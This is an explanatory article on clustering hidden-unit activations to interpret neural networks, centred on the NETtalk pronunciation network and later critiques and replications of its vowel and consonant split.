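# Cluster analysis of hidden-unit activations in neural networks, from NETtalk to language models

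## Hidden units and how cluster analysis works

Cluster analysis of hidden-unit activations is a method for studying what an artificial neural network has learned. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records its hidden-unit activity for each one, and uses a clustering program to group the inputs that produce the most similar activity. The method became widely known through NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University and Charles Rosenberg of Princeton University recorded its internal activity in 1986 and 1987, and the tree they drew from the recordings separated vowels from consonants. Other researchers soon applied the method to networks that predicted words or recognised strings of symbols. The two-dimensional maps now common in work on deep networks, such as t-SNE and UMAP plots, start from the same kind of recording.

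### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing units. Each unit has an activity, a number that changes with the input. The units are linked by connections, each with a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. To calculate a unit's activity, the computer multiplies the activity of each unit feeding into it by the weight on that connection, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) gives the logistic function, y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as a typical choice. It converts any total x to a number between 0 and 1. For example, −3 becomes 0.05, 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes 0.95.

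In the most common design, the units form layers. Input units hold the raw data, such as the letters of a word, and output units hold the answer, such as the speech sound that one of those letters stands for. At least one layer of hidden units lies between them. The designer decides what each input and output unit stands for, but training determines the role of the hidden units. The usual training method is back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described for networks of this kind. It measures the difference between the network's output and the correct output, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that difference. After many thousands of adjustments, each hidden unit responds to something, but researchers can't tell what it is from the network's design.

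For any one input, the activities of all the units in a hidden layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of two hidden units might produce (0.9, 0.1) for one input and (0.2, 0.8) for another. These numbers can serve as coordinates, with one axis for each hidden unit, so that every activation vector is a point in what is called the activation space. This space is a plane when there are two hidden units. A layer of 80 units needs 80 dimensions, which nobody can picture, but distances between points are calculated in the same way.

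In a simple layered network, the output units receive only the hidden activities, so two inputs can produce different outputs only if they land on different points in this space. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, gives this as the reason to map the points and treats their relative positions as a guide to how the network operates.

### Why reading single units fails

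Hidden layers are hard to interpret because they usually use distributed representations. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit, so a researcher who has found the unit for "vowel" has found where the network keeps that distinction. In a distributed representation, as Hinton defines it, the concepts we have words for correspond to patterns of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many of these patterns. This allows the same number of units to represent more things. Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten things if each thing has its own unit, but up to 1,024 if each has its own pattern. However, the activity of a single unit then reveals little about what is being represented. If a unit comes on for half the vowels and a few consonants, a researcher has to look at the other units to narrow down the sound.

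Hinton adds that whether a network counts as "local" or "distributed" depends on the terms used to describe it. One can always invent new terms under which the same network counts as local. A unit that looks jumbled to a researcher who thinks in phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) may cleanly track a property that has no name.

Researchers could understand the smallest networks of the mid-1980s by looking at their weights. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, and drew the 24 weights into each of the six hidden units that encoded a person. The drawing showed that one unit separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each training step, so that only the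 useful weights stayed large enough to notice.

NETtalk, with 80 hidden units, had 18,629 adjustable parameters, and each hidden unit took input from 203 other units and sent output to 26. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, examined the hidden units one by one. They could characterise a few with certainty, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. When they trained the same design again from different random starting weights, it performed about as well, but they could not find units in the two networks that did the same job. Even a complete unit-by-unit description of one network would therefore not have described the other. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, judged direct inspection "difficult or impossible" at this scale and turned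 to statistics that treat the hidden layer as a whole.

### From recordings to a tree

The analyst first freezes the weights so that every activation vector comes from the same network. The analyst then runs the network on a set of inputs and records the activation vector for each.

Recording a vector of hidden-unit activations for each input usually produces far too many points for a readable tree. Bullinaria's network for reading aloud, a later relative of NETtalk, produced 12,744 points from 2,998 short words. Analysts normally group the vectors by a label of their choice and average each group, unit by unit, into one mean vector. If the letter t gives (0.1, 0.9) in one word and (0.3, 0.7) in another, its mean vector is (0.2, 0.8). Rosenberg averaged by phoneme, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged by letter-to-sound correspondence, a pairing such as c with /k/. Averaging by correspondence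 keeps the c of "cat" separate from the k of "kit".

The next step is to choose a measure of distance between two vectors. The most familiar is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used this measure. Rosenberg's separate analysis used 1 − r, where r is the correlation coefficient. This distance is 0 when two patterns rise and fall together perfectly across the units, 1 when they have no linear relation, and 2 when one is high exactly where the other is low. The two measures can disagree because correlation ignores how active the layer is overall and compares only the shape of the pattern. For example, the vectors (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.8) are 0.346 apart in Euclidean distance, but they are perfectly correlated, so 1 − r is 0. It is not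 obvious which measure suits a network better because, as Bullinaria points out, the network itself doesn't compute these distances.

A distance between points does not yet give a distance between groups of points, and for that the analyst picks a linkage rule. The three common ones take all the pairs with one member in each group and differ in what they do with the distances:

- single linkage uses the smallest, the distance between the nearest members;
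- complete linkage uses the largest, the distance between the farthest members;
- average linkage uses the mean of them all.

(Rosenberg's paper calls the third rule "centroid". Textbooks keep that name for the distance between the two groups' average points.)

The linkage rule can change the shape of the tree as well as its measurements. Take four inputs whose activities on a single hidden unit are 0.10, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.43. All the rules first join 0.10 with 0.20. Single linkage then adds 0.31 to that pair, because the nearest member is only 0.11 away, and adds 0.43 last, so the tree looks like a staircase. Complete linkage uses the distance to the farthest member, which is 0.21, so it joins 0.31 to 0.43 instead and ends with two pairs. Tibshirani (2013), in *Clustering 2*, calls single linkage's tendency chaining, because one close pair is enough to merge two groups, which can grow long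 and straggling. Complete linkage keeps groups compact, but a point may end up closer to members of another group than to some of its own. Average linkage is a compromise, but it has a defect. Squaring every distance keeps the distances in the same order but can change an average-linkage tree, while the groupings from single and complete linkage stay the same.

Once these choices are made, each mean vector starts as its own group. The program merges the two closest groups, calculates the distances from the new group to all the others, and repeats until one group is left. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's analysis had 79 mean vectors, which means 3,081 distances at the start and 78 merges. In *Hierarchical Clustering*, Murtagh describes such algorithms as greedy and their steps as irreversible, meaning that the program takes the best merge available at each step and never undoes one, even if a later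 merge makes it look like a poor choice.

A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the merges. Each mean vector is a leaf at the bottom, and each merge is a fork whose height is the distance between the two clusters it joins. The analyst then looks at which leaves are grouped together and names the branches.

### Four vectors on two hidden units

A small invented case shows all of this with numbers. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and the mean vectors for four letters are a (0.9, 0.1), e (0.8, 0.3), t (0.2, 0.8) and s (0.1, 0.5). The Euclidean distances between them are:

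| | e | t | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.224 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| e | | 0.781 | 0.728 |
| t | | | 0.316 |

The smallest entry is 0.224, so a and e merge first. The new group is at least 0.728 from either remaining letter under any of the three rules. The distance from t to s is only 0.316, so those two merge next. Two groups remain, with four distances between their members: 0.990, 0.894, 0.781 and 0.728. Complete linkage joins the groups at the largest of these, 0.990, single linkage at the smallest, 0.728, and average linkage at their mean, 0.848. Here the linkage rule changes only the height of the last fork. With average linkage the dendrogram looks like this (heights not to scale):

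```
0.848        ┌───────┴───────┐
0.316        │           ┌───┴───┐
0.224    ┌───┴───┐       │       │
         a       e       t       s
```

The height of the fork where two letters' branches first meet shows how different the letters are. The left-to-right order of the leaves has no meaning, which James (2013), in *Unsupervised Learning*, says people often misunderstand. The two branches below any fork can swap places without changing the tree, so a tree with n leaves can be drawn in 2^(n−1) equally correct ways, or eight in this case. The drawing above puts e beside t, but another would put a beside t, even though a and t are the farthest apart of all the pairs.

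A horizontal cut across the tree divides the items into groups. A cut at height 0.5 gives two groups, {a, e} and {t, s}. A cut at 0.25 gives three, because t and s have not yet merged. James notes that people often choose the cut by eye and that the right height is often unclear.

### A tree for any data

The procedure returns a tree for any input, even random numbers or points with no grouping. Suppose one hidden unit is off for sounds made with the lips and on for sounds made with the tongue behind the teeth, while another is off for unvoiced sounds and on for voiced ones. Then p is (0, 0), b is (0, 1), t is (1, 0) and d is (1, 1), and the four sounds sit at the corners of a square. Each is at distance 1 from two others, so neither distinction is larger. Complete linkage still joins two neighbouring corners, then the other two, and then the two pairs at 1.414, the length of the diagonal.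 The way the program breaks ties determines whether the tree splits the sounds into lip and tongue or into voiced and unvoiced. Either tree would look like evidence about which distinction comes first in the network. James makes the same point with a crowd of people in which the best division into two groups is by sex and the best division into three is by nationality. No tree can show both divisions, because every group in a tree has to fit entirely inside a larger one.

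The analyst also names the branches. In the four-letter example, the program received eight numbers and no information about language. It put a and e on one branch and s and t on the other, which fits "vowels" and "consonants" but fits "early in the alphabet" and "late in the alphabet" equally well. The analyst uses labels before clustering as well. Averaging the activations by phoneme will produce a tree of phonemes, even if the network's activity depends more on something else, such as the letter's position in the word.

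Two other methods work on the same activation vectors and are often used alongside the trees. K-means divides the points into k groups, where the analyst chooses k in advance. It starts from a random division, computes the average point of each group, moves every point to the group whose average is nearest, and repeats those two steps until no point moves. The result has no hierarchy and can change with the random start. For the letters a, e, t and s, the best division into two groups is again {a, e} and {t, s}.

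Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions instead of groups. The first component is the direction in activation space along which the points vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A plot of the first two or three components can represent a space of 80 dimensions, but it leaves out any variation along the others. In the four-letter example, the first component accounts for 93% of the variance, with a and e towards one end and t and s towards the other.

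## The NETtalk experiment and its tree of letters and sounds

### The task and the network

English spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. The letter a is long in almost every word ending in "ave", such as "brave" and "gave", but not in "have". Commercial speech synthesisers of the 1980s looked up common and irregular words in a stored table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead used back-propagation to train their network on text paired with the correct phonemes, without giving it a table or rules.

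The network's input is a window of seven characters, and its task is to produce the phoneme for the middle one, using the three characters on each side as context. When the window holds "a cat" with a space at either end, the middle letter is c and the correct output is /k/. The text then shifts by one character, the second a moves to the middle, and the network produces the next phoneme. The window size was a compromise between accuracy and training time. Nearby letters carry much of the information needed to pronounce a letter, and a network with a seven-character window took only a few days to train on the computers of the time. A window of eleven did slightly better.

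Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Only one of the 29 is on at a time. The seven positions have 203 input units in total, which feed 80 hidden units in the standard version, and these feed 26 output units. Twenty-one output units represent articulatory features, such as where in the mouth a sound is made, whether it is voiced, and how high the tongue is for a vowel. The phoneme /p/ is coded as unvoiced, labial (made with the lips) and a stop (made by briefly blocking the air). The code for /b/ differs only in that it is voiced. The other five output units encode stress and syllable boundaries. Vowels receive a stress level, and all other letters an arrow pointing towards the stress. A silent letter has its own symbol, which lets "phone" line up letter by letter with /f-on-/.

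This design accounts for the 18,629 adjustable parameters. Connections into the hidden layer make up 203 × 80 = 16,240 of them, and connections out of it make up 80 × 26 = 2,080. The other 309 are thresholds, one for each unit, according to Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models*. A threshold sets how much input a unit needs before it becomes active.

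### Training and accuracy

Every weight started at a random value between −0.3 and 0.3. The randomness was necessary because hidden units that start out identical receive identical corrections and so stay identical. The program then moved each word through the window and adjusted the weights after the word ended. An output vector rarely matches any phoneme's code exactly, so the network's guess was the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the output.

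The first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a child in first grade. The network reached 95% correct phonemes after 50 passes through it, and got 78% right on the next 439 words from the same child without further training. The second text was a pocket dictionary of 20,012 words, from which Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the 1,000 most common. They varied the size of the hidden layer on these words, and the network reached 98% with 120 hidden units and 82% with only direct connections from letters to outputs. Most of the task therefore does not need a hidden layer, and the hidden units mainly help the network make better use of combinations of letters.

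These scores are for individual phonemes, and whole words are harder to pronounce correctly. Another version of NETtalk, which Rosenberg trained on a much larger part of the dictionary, got 92% of phonemes right but only 56% of words.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that the network lacked the capacity to memorise its words. Random changes of up to 0.5 in every weight hardly affected performance, so about four bits are enough to specify each weight, or roughly 80,000 bits for the whole network. The dictionary takes nearly 2,000,000. This is a good argument for the full dictionary, but the network they went on to analyse had learned only 1,000 words. A twentieth of the dictionary takes about 100,000 bits, and common words tend to be short, so the two figures are much closer in this case. Better evidence comes from performance on new words. The network with 120 hidden units, trained on the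 1,000 common words alone, got 77% of the phonemes right across the entire dictionary. It must have learned regularities of English spelling, and the next question was how the hidden layer represented them.

Early in training, the network began to distinguish vowels from consonants, but it produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. Through a speech synthesiser, this sounded like babbling. After long training, few of its errors put a vowel in place of a consonant or the reverse.

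### Activity in the hidden layer

Sejnowski and Rosenberg analyzed a standard network with 80 hidden units that was 95% correct on the 1,000 common words. Before using any statistics, they drew the hidden layer as two rows of 40 squares, with the area of each square showing how active that unit was, and compared the drawings for different letters in different words. One set of drawings was for words whose middle letter had the vowel sound of "bet".

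On average, about 16 of the 80 hidden units (20%) were highly active for each input, and most of the others were almost inactive. This ruled out both a local code and what the researchers called a "holographic" one, in which all 80 units would have contributed to some extent. Many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or letter-sound pairs.

Because so many hidden units seemed to respond to pairings of letters and sounds, Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the layer was organised mainly by letter-to-sound correspondence. To test this, they clustered the mean activation vectors for the 79 correspondences using complete linkage. Stephen Hanson and Andrew Olson helped with the statistics.

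The tree was a weak test of the hypothesis that correspondences are the main organising variable, because a tree of averages has one leaf for each correspondence however much the patterns behind that leaf differ. Testing the hypothesis properly would require comparing the spread of the points within each correspondence with the distances between correspondences. The tree shows only how the average patterns for the correspondences relate to one another.

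### The tree

The highest fork completely separated the vowels from the consonants. The scale beside the published tree runs to 3.5. Two vectors are that far apart when, for example, about 12 of the 80 units are fully on in one and fully off in the other.

The network hardly ever confused vowels with consonants, so its hidden layer had to separate them to some degree. The tree also shows that, on average, the difference between vowels and consonants was larger than any other in the layer, which the network's accuracy alone did not guarantee.

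Below the top fork, the vowels divided by letter, so the various sounds of a tended to be grouped together, as did those of each other vowel letter. The consonants were grouped more by sound than by letter. Grouping by sound puts the c of "cat" near the k of "kit" rather than the c of "city". Sejnowski and Rosenberg described the consonants in 1987 as following a "mixed strategy" based more on the similarity of their sounds. The 1988 chapter describes the same tree without that qualification, with the consonants grouped by sound alone. The earlier wording is safer. The lower branches may also depend on how the analyst averages and how the designer codes the output, since Rosenberg's separate analysis by phoneme found the same top split with a different arrangement beneath it.

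Sejnowski and Rosenberg also studied how the network learned the two sounds of the letter c. It is usually soft, like s, before e, i or y, as in "center" and "icy", and hard, like k, elsewhere. The hard c is about twice as common in the training words, and the network learned it faster, though it eventually learned the soft c perfectly too. Children learning to read also find the soft c harder.

For the letter c, they clustered the activation patterns from the different contexts in which it stood in the middle of the window. Rosenberg reported in one sentence that the patterns contained regularities and subregularities, even for irregular cases. The summary gives no distances and does not list the groups, so there is little to check. Still, this design is better suited than the 79-vector tree to testing whether the network represents an exception separately or groups it with similar words,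 because averaging over all soft c's would hide the difference.

### Three networks with the same tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the clustering on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were "completely different", but the three trees had the same hierarchy, with some differences in detail. The researchers also could not find units with matching functions in different networks, so they concluded that the properties that stay constant across networks lie in groups of units rather than in single units or connections. If the same is true of the brain, they argued, a detailed map of the connections between neurons in the cortex may reveal little about what the cortex does, and neuroscientists should instead look for assemblies of cells larger than a single neuron but smaller than the whole network.

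Networks with different weights can produce similar trees partly because the numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Renumbering a trained network's 80 hidden units, and moving each unit's connections with it, changes the table of weights but not the network's outputs or the distances between activation vectors. There are about 7 × 10^118 such orderings, and training favours none of them, so two networks could learn the same solution and still have different weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg evidently meant more than renumbering, because they also reported that they could not match units by function. But they described no procedure for matching units, so it is hard to tell how different the three solutions were.

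A tree drawn from whole activation vectors also cannot show which group of units carries a distinction, because the clustering program sorted correspondences, not hidden units, and each distance combined all 80 units. Suppose that five units switch fully from off to on between vowels and consonants while the other 75 stay the same. The distance is the square root of 5, about 2.24. It is also 2.24 if all 80 units change by 0.25. The tree would be the same whether a small assembly or the entire layer carried the distinction. The proposal about assemblies of intermediate size rests more on the finding that about 16 units were active at a time, which came from inspection, not from the trees.

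The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that the main features of the tree were not an accident of one set of starting weights, since the vowels separated from the consonants in all three networks. But three is a small sample. If only half of all such networks had the split, three chosen at random would still all show it one time in eight. Sejnowski and Rosenberg gave no figure for how closely the trees agreed, and numerical measures of similarity between networks became common only later.

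The three networks also had the same design and the same codes for letters and sounds, so their agreement could reflect either what back-propagation tends to discover or what the researchers put into the task. Testing an untrained network on the same words, or a network with a different output code, would have helped separate these explanations.

Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1989) at Purdue University provided some independent evidence when they rebuilt NETtalk for *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*. They kept the 203 inputs, used 32 output units for articulatory features, and trained separate networks on English and Spanish. Like Sejnowski and Rosenberg, they averaged the vectors for each letter-to-sound correspondence and clustered the means with complete linkage. In the English network, trained on a first-grade transcript from the same published collection, the vowel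 letters again formed one large cluster apart from the consonant letters. The consonants grouped less neatly. Some groups held the different sounds of one letter, such as t, and others held several letters, such as m and n. The Spanish network also separated the vowels, and its consonants fell into clearer groups by sound. Spanish spelling is far more regular than English, and the researchers had also written the Spanish transcription from rules, while the English one contained a first-grader's slips.

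Tenorio and colleagues drew trees at several points during training, which the original study had not done. In the English network, the height of the top fork grew from 2.8 after five passes to 3.4 after 25, and the vowel letters gradually moved away from the rest. In the Spanish network, i, u and y were still among the consonants after four passes, and all the vowel letters came together only by the sixth. These trees partly make up for the lack of an untrained network to compare against, because they show the vowel cluster forming as the weights changed. The results also show that a network doesn't need that cluster to pronounce most vowels correctly, since the Spanish network got 86% of them right after two passes, well before its tree had a single branch for them.

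### A speech network with readable units

Jeffrey Elman and David Zipser, at the University of California, San Diego, found the same division between vowels and consonants in a network small enough to inspect directly. In *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988), they worked with recorded sound instead of spelling. One man spoke the syllables ba, bi, bu, da, di, du, ga, gi and gu about 56 times each, for a total of 505 recordings. Elman and Zipser cut a 32-millisecond consonant portion and a 32-millisecond vowel portion from each recording. This gave 18 types of sound, since they counted the d of "da" separately from the d of "di". The network received the strength of the sound at different frequencies and times through 320 input units. It had six hidden units and had to produce a nine-digit binary label for each type.

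Elman and Zipser assigned the labels at random, so the correct answers did not mark a sound as a consonant or a vowel, or link one d with another. After a million training steps, one hidden unit was on for all nine consonant types and off for all nine vowel types. Another was on only for the three types of d, even though the sound of a d varies greatly with the vowel that follows it. Some of the other units could be interpreted only in combination with others. One was on for both g and the vowel i, and the consonant unit distinguished the two.

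To find this out, Elman and Zipser averaged each unit's activity for each type of sound, the same first step Sejnowski and Rosenberg took. The result was a grid of 18 rows and six columns, which they could read by eye. The corresponding grid for NETtalk has 79 rows and 80 columns, or 6,320 numbers. A tree makes that many numbers manageable.

The two studies do not really conflict over single units. NETtalk had a vowel unit too, among many units that were harder to describe. When Elman and Zipser trained networks to reproduce their input instead of labelling it, units generally corresponded more closely to types of sound in networks with fewer units, but units with no obvious description were also common. The set of units also changed from run to run with the random starting weights, although some kinds of unit came up often and others, such as a unit that was on only for the vowel u, never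 appeared. In these small networks, then, some kinds of unit recurred, but not in the same place in the network.

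## Why the vowel and consonant split appears

NETtalk never received labels for vowels and consonants, but the cluster tree of its hidden-unit activations put them on separate branches. The distinction may have come from the output code, because the standard version learned to produce articulatory features, which similar sounds share. It may also have come from English spelling, because letters such as a and e nearly always stand for vowels when they are not silent. The input code for single letters did not supply it, because each letter has its own unit and the codes for a and e therefore differ as much as the codes for a and t.

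### The output code

The most direct criticism of the NETtalk result is that the training targets already separated vowels from consonants. Paul Verschure made this criticism in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* (1992), responding to Patricia Churchland and Sejnowski, who had written in 1989 that the network learned the organisation of its hidden layer and was not programmed with it. Verschure sorted the phoneme codes into vowels and consonants and counted the features in each class. "Tensed" occurs in nine vowels and no consonants, "stop" occurs in seven consonants and no vowels, and only 8 of the 24 features occur in both classes. Only one of the 51 symbols, for a sound in "logic", has the code of the opposite class. Verschure concluded that the split was "put in by the designers of the system".

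In the longer *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure uses the same argument to explain that networks with different starting weights gave the same clusters because they all had the same targets. Verschure adds that researchers could have found the distinction more efficiently by rearranging the table of codes than by training a network on it.

Verschure's count overstates how different the codes for vowels and consonants are. According to the appendix of Sejnowski and Rosenberg's paper, vowels and consonants share six output units for position in the mouth. One of these units, for example, represents both consonants made with the lips and the frontmost vowels. Verschure counted the six units as 12 features, and counted "unvoiced" as another, although it only means that the "voiced" unit is off. In the code the network was trained on, /p/ and the vowel of "bit" both switch on the shared lip-and-front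 unit and differ in two others, "stop" and "high". /p/ and /t/ also differ in two units, so on these features /p/ is no closer to /t/ than to the vowel of "bit".

However, Verschure's tables leave out the stress units, which encoded stress levels for vowels and arrows for other letters, and so almost labelled each letter as a vowel or not. They add at least two more differences between /p/ and the vowel of "bit", and none between /p/ and /t/ when the arrows point the same way. Verschure was right that the output code could have produced the split in the standard network, but the stress units are better evidence for this than the articulatory features.

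Verschure also pointed to a network that Gorman and Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell the sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks. Its input was a sound spectrum instead of discrete symbols, and the researchers could not describe its hidden units in terms of simple features. Verschure took this as a sign that symbols appear in a hidden layer only if a designer has described the task in symbols. But the passage Verschure quotes is about single hidden units and does not cover whether the sonar network's activation vectors fell into groups. Most of NETtalk's single units were hard to name as well.

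### A separate output unit for each phoneme

Rosenberg had trained a version of NETtalk without articulatory features or stress units five years before Verschure's paper, which does not cite that work. Each of the network's 55 output units stood for one phoneme or special symbol, an idea that came from Jerome Feldman. Any two phonemes therefore differ in exactly two units, so /p/ is as far from /b/ as from any vowel. Rosenberg analyzed the 48 phonemes that occurred in the test words. Four other phonemes and three special symbols made up the remaining outputs.

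Training consisted of ten passes through about 16,000 dictionary words. (The paper also gives the number as 11,000, but its total of 160,000 presentations fits 16,000.) Rosenberg then ran the network on 1,000 new words, and it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the words right. He clustered the mean vectors for the phonemes, using 1 − r as the distance and average linkage. He left out of the means any windows in which the network got the phoneme wrong, but including them did not change the pattern much.

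The vowels and consonants separated again, with one main branch holding only vowels and the other holding consonants with two exceptions. Complete linkage gave similar results. The output code can't be the whole explanation, because the split also appeared with a code in which all phonemes were equally different.

Rosenberg then used factor analysis to look more closely at ten vowels, leaving out diphthongs such as the vowel of "bite", during which the tongue moves. Factor analysis is a method for explaining the correlations among many variables with a few underlying ones, called factors. It starts from principal components and rotates them to make them easier to interpret. Each vowel's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

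Three factors covered 68% of the variance. The vowels of "caught", "father" and "bat", all made with a low tongue, had the highest loadings on one factor. "Boot" and "book", made towards the back of the mouth, had loadings of about 0.9 on another. "Beat" and "bit", made towards the front, had loadings of about 0.8 on the third. Schwa, the weak vowel at the start of "about", was an anomaly because it is a central vowel but had a loading of 0.68 on the "front" factor.

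To test this reading of the factors, Rosenberg used linear regression to predict textbook values for the tongue's position and height in each vowel from the three loadings. The predictions correlated with the textbook values at 0.96 for both position and height. With only ten vowels, even three random predictors would explain a third of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, but the loadings explained 92%. Rosenberg did not test the regression on any vowels other than the ten used to fit it.

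The network's mistakes gave a partial check. Rosenberg recorded how often the network produced each phoneme in response to each target, then ran the same analyses on this table of confusions. The network rarely mixed up consonants, apart from four pairs such as the th sounds of "this" and "thin". It made more errors on vowels, and tended to replace a vowel with one made in a similar way. Four factors from the confusions predicted position at 0.87 and height at 0.85, but neither result quite reached statistical significance. Because this check does not use the hidden activations, it suggests that the arrangement of the hidden layer affects what the network does. It doesn't show that the arrangement reflects tongue position, since a network that works from letters would also confuse vowels that share spellings.

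### Why the two trees differ lower down

Below the top fork, Rosenberg's tree roughly reverses the pattern in the tree of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, where vowels grouped by letter and consonants mostly by sound. In Rosenberg's tree, the vowels divided by tongue position and then by height, while the consonants grouped by the letter that usually stands for them. One group held /t/, both th sounds, "sh" and "ch", all of which the letter t can stand for, as in "nation" and "nature". Another held /p/ and /f/, presumably because of words like "phone", where the training data pair p with /f/ and treat h as silent.

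For the consonants, the most likely reason is the change of output code. In the standard network, /t/ and /d/ had nearly the same targets, which favored similar hidden patterns. With one output unit for each phoneme, /t/ and /d/ have no more in common at the output than /t/ and /m/, so the main similarity left between different consonants is that some are spelled with the same letter.

For the vowels, the change in what the researchers averaged probably matters more. The mean vector for a letter-to-sound correspondence comes from one letter, while the mean vector for a phoneme combines all the letters that can stand for it. Two vowel sounds with similar spellings will therefore have similar means even if the hidden layer represents only letters, so the vowels may have grouped by letter in both trees.

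The studies also used different training sets and distance measures, so neither explanation is certain. Clustering the 79 correspondences in the network with 55 outputs would have shown which differences came from the averaging and which from the output code.

### How much of the map is in the spelling

Rosenberg asked why the hidden layer should reflect tongue positions that nobody had given the network, and went back to the dictionary to look for them. This table gives the percentage of times that each vowel corresponded to each letter in the 20,000 words:

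| Vowel of | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 32.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| caught | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| boot | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| book | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| bun | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| beat | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| bit | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| bet | 6.2 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
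| bat | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| about (schwa) | 24.8 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 13.5 | 0.5 |

Vowels made in similar ways often share letters. Rosenberg ran the same factor analysis and regression on these percentages, without a network. They predicted tongue position at 0.95, almost as well as the hidden layer did, and height at 0.79.

Suppose a hidden layer only copied the middle letter, with one unit for each letter. Its mean vector for each vowel would be that vowel's row in the table, written as fractions. The vowels in "boot" and "book" would be 0.06 apart in Euclidean distance, those in "father" and "caught" 0.13, and those in "father" and "beat" 0.94. A tree of these vectors would group the vowels partly by tongue position, although the layer has no information about sound.

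Rosenberg's network did more than copy the letter. In the copying layer, the vowel of "bat" would be closer to the vowel of "father" (a distance of 0.95) than to that of "bet" (1.32), but Rosenberg's tree grouped it with "bet" and the other front vowels. The hidden layer also predicted vowel height better than the spelling percentages did, explaining 92% of the variance against 62%. Rosenberg suggested that predicting height takes information from several letters at once. This is plausible, since the network also received the letters on both sides, while the spelling percentages use only the middle letter. However, ten vowels are a small sample for comparing the two fits.

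A network needs even less to separate vowels from consonants than to produce the vowel map. The version of NETtalk with no hidden units, which got 82% of the phonemes right, could only add up separate contributions from the seven letters. The middle letter alone largely determines whether the phoneme is a vowel, and y and silent letters cause most of the difficulty. Because a network can make this distinction without a hidden layer, finding the split in a hidden layer is weak evidence that the network has discovered something sophisticated.

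In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (1994), the computer scientist Chris Thornton disagreed with Verschure about where the split came from, writing that the network learned it from the data rather than being given it in advance. But he also argued more broadly that cluster trees are mainly evidence about the statistics of the training data, not about the network. He based this on work by Finch and Chater, who obtained word classes like those in Elman's later network by counting neighbouring words.

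For NETtalk, Thornton's view of where the split comes from is better supported than Verschure's. The designers chose the codes but not English spelling, and Rosenberg's network still separated vowels from consonants without the helpful output code. But Thornton's conclusion about cluster trees goes too far. A body of text contains many regularities, and counting shows only that a given one is available to learn. The tree gives evidence of which ones a particular network learned and how much they affect its hidden activity.

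### The order of training

The reconstruction of NETtalk at Purdue shows that the order of the training data also matters. In *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development-Cluster Plots*, Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz (1990) printed the trees from each stage of training on a common scale, so their heights are comparable. But the reconstruction can't separate the effects of spelling from those of the output code, because the researchers kept articulatory features at the output.

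The top fork of the English tree rose from 2.8 to 3.4 during training, but the groups it separated changed. After five passes, the most distinct items were the spaces between words and the full stops, rather than the vowels. Spaces and full stops make up about one in six characters, and their output codes are unlike those of any pronounced letter. After a single pass, they were the only items the network got right. By the 25th pass, the researchers counted them as part of the non-vowel cluster. The fork's rise therefore shows that the hidden patterns spread apart, but it does not measure the growth of a single gap between vowels and consonants.

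Tenorio and colleagues also trained a network on Spanish and then on English. During the English training, the top fork rose from 2.5 to over 3.5, but some correspondences for u and i left the vowel cluster and joined a group with m, n, t and d. In the network trained only on English, the vowel letters stayed together. Both networks had the same output code, so the difference is evidence against Verschure's claim that the targets force every network into the same clusters. The researchers concluded that the statistics of the input, including its order, accounted for all the interesting behaviour of their networks.

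### Why broad distinctions come first

Spelling explains how a network could learn to separate vowels from consonants, but not why NETtalk did so early in training, when its output still sounded like babbling. Later networks unrelated to speech also learned broad distinctions first. In 2004, Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a network that learned the properties of plants and animals. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

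Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order for a simpler deep linear network, in which each unit passes on the weighted sum of its inputs without applying the logistic function. Adding a hidden layer doesn't let such a network compute anything new, but it changes the course of learning. The derivation assumes that the weights start small, learning is slow, and the inputs are uncorrelated.

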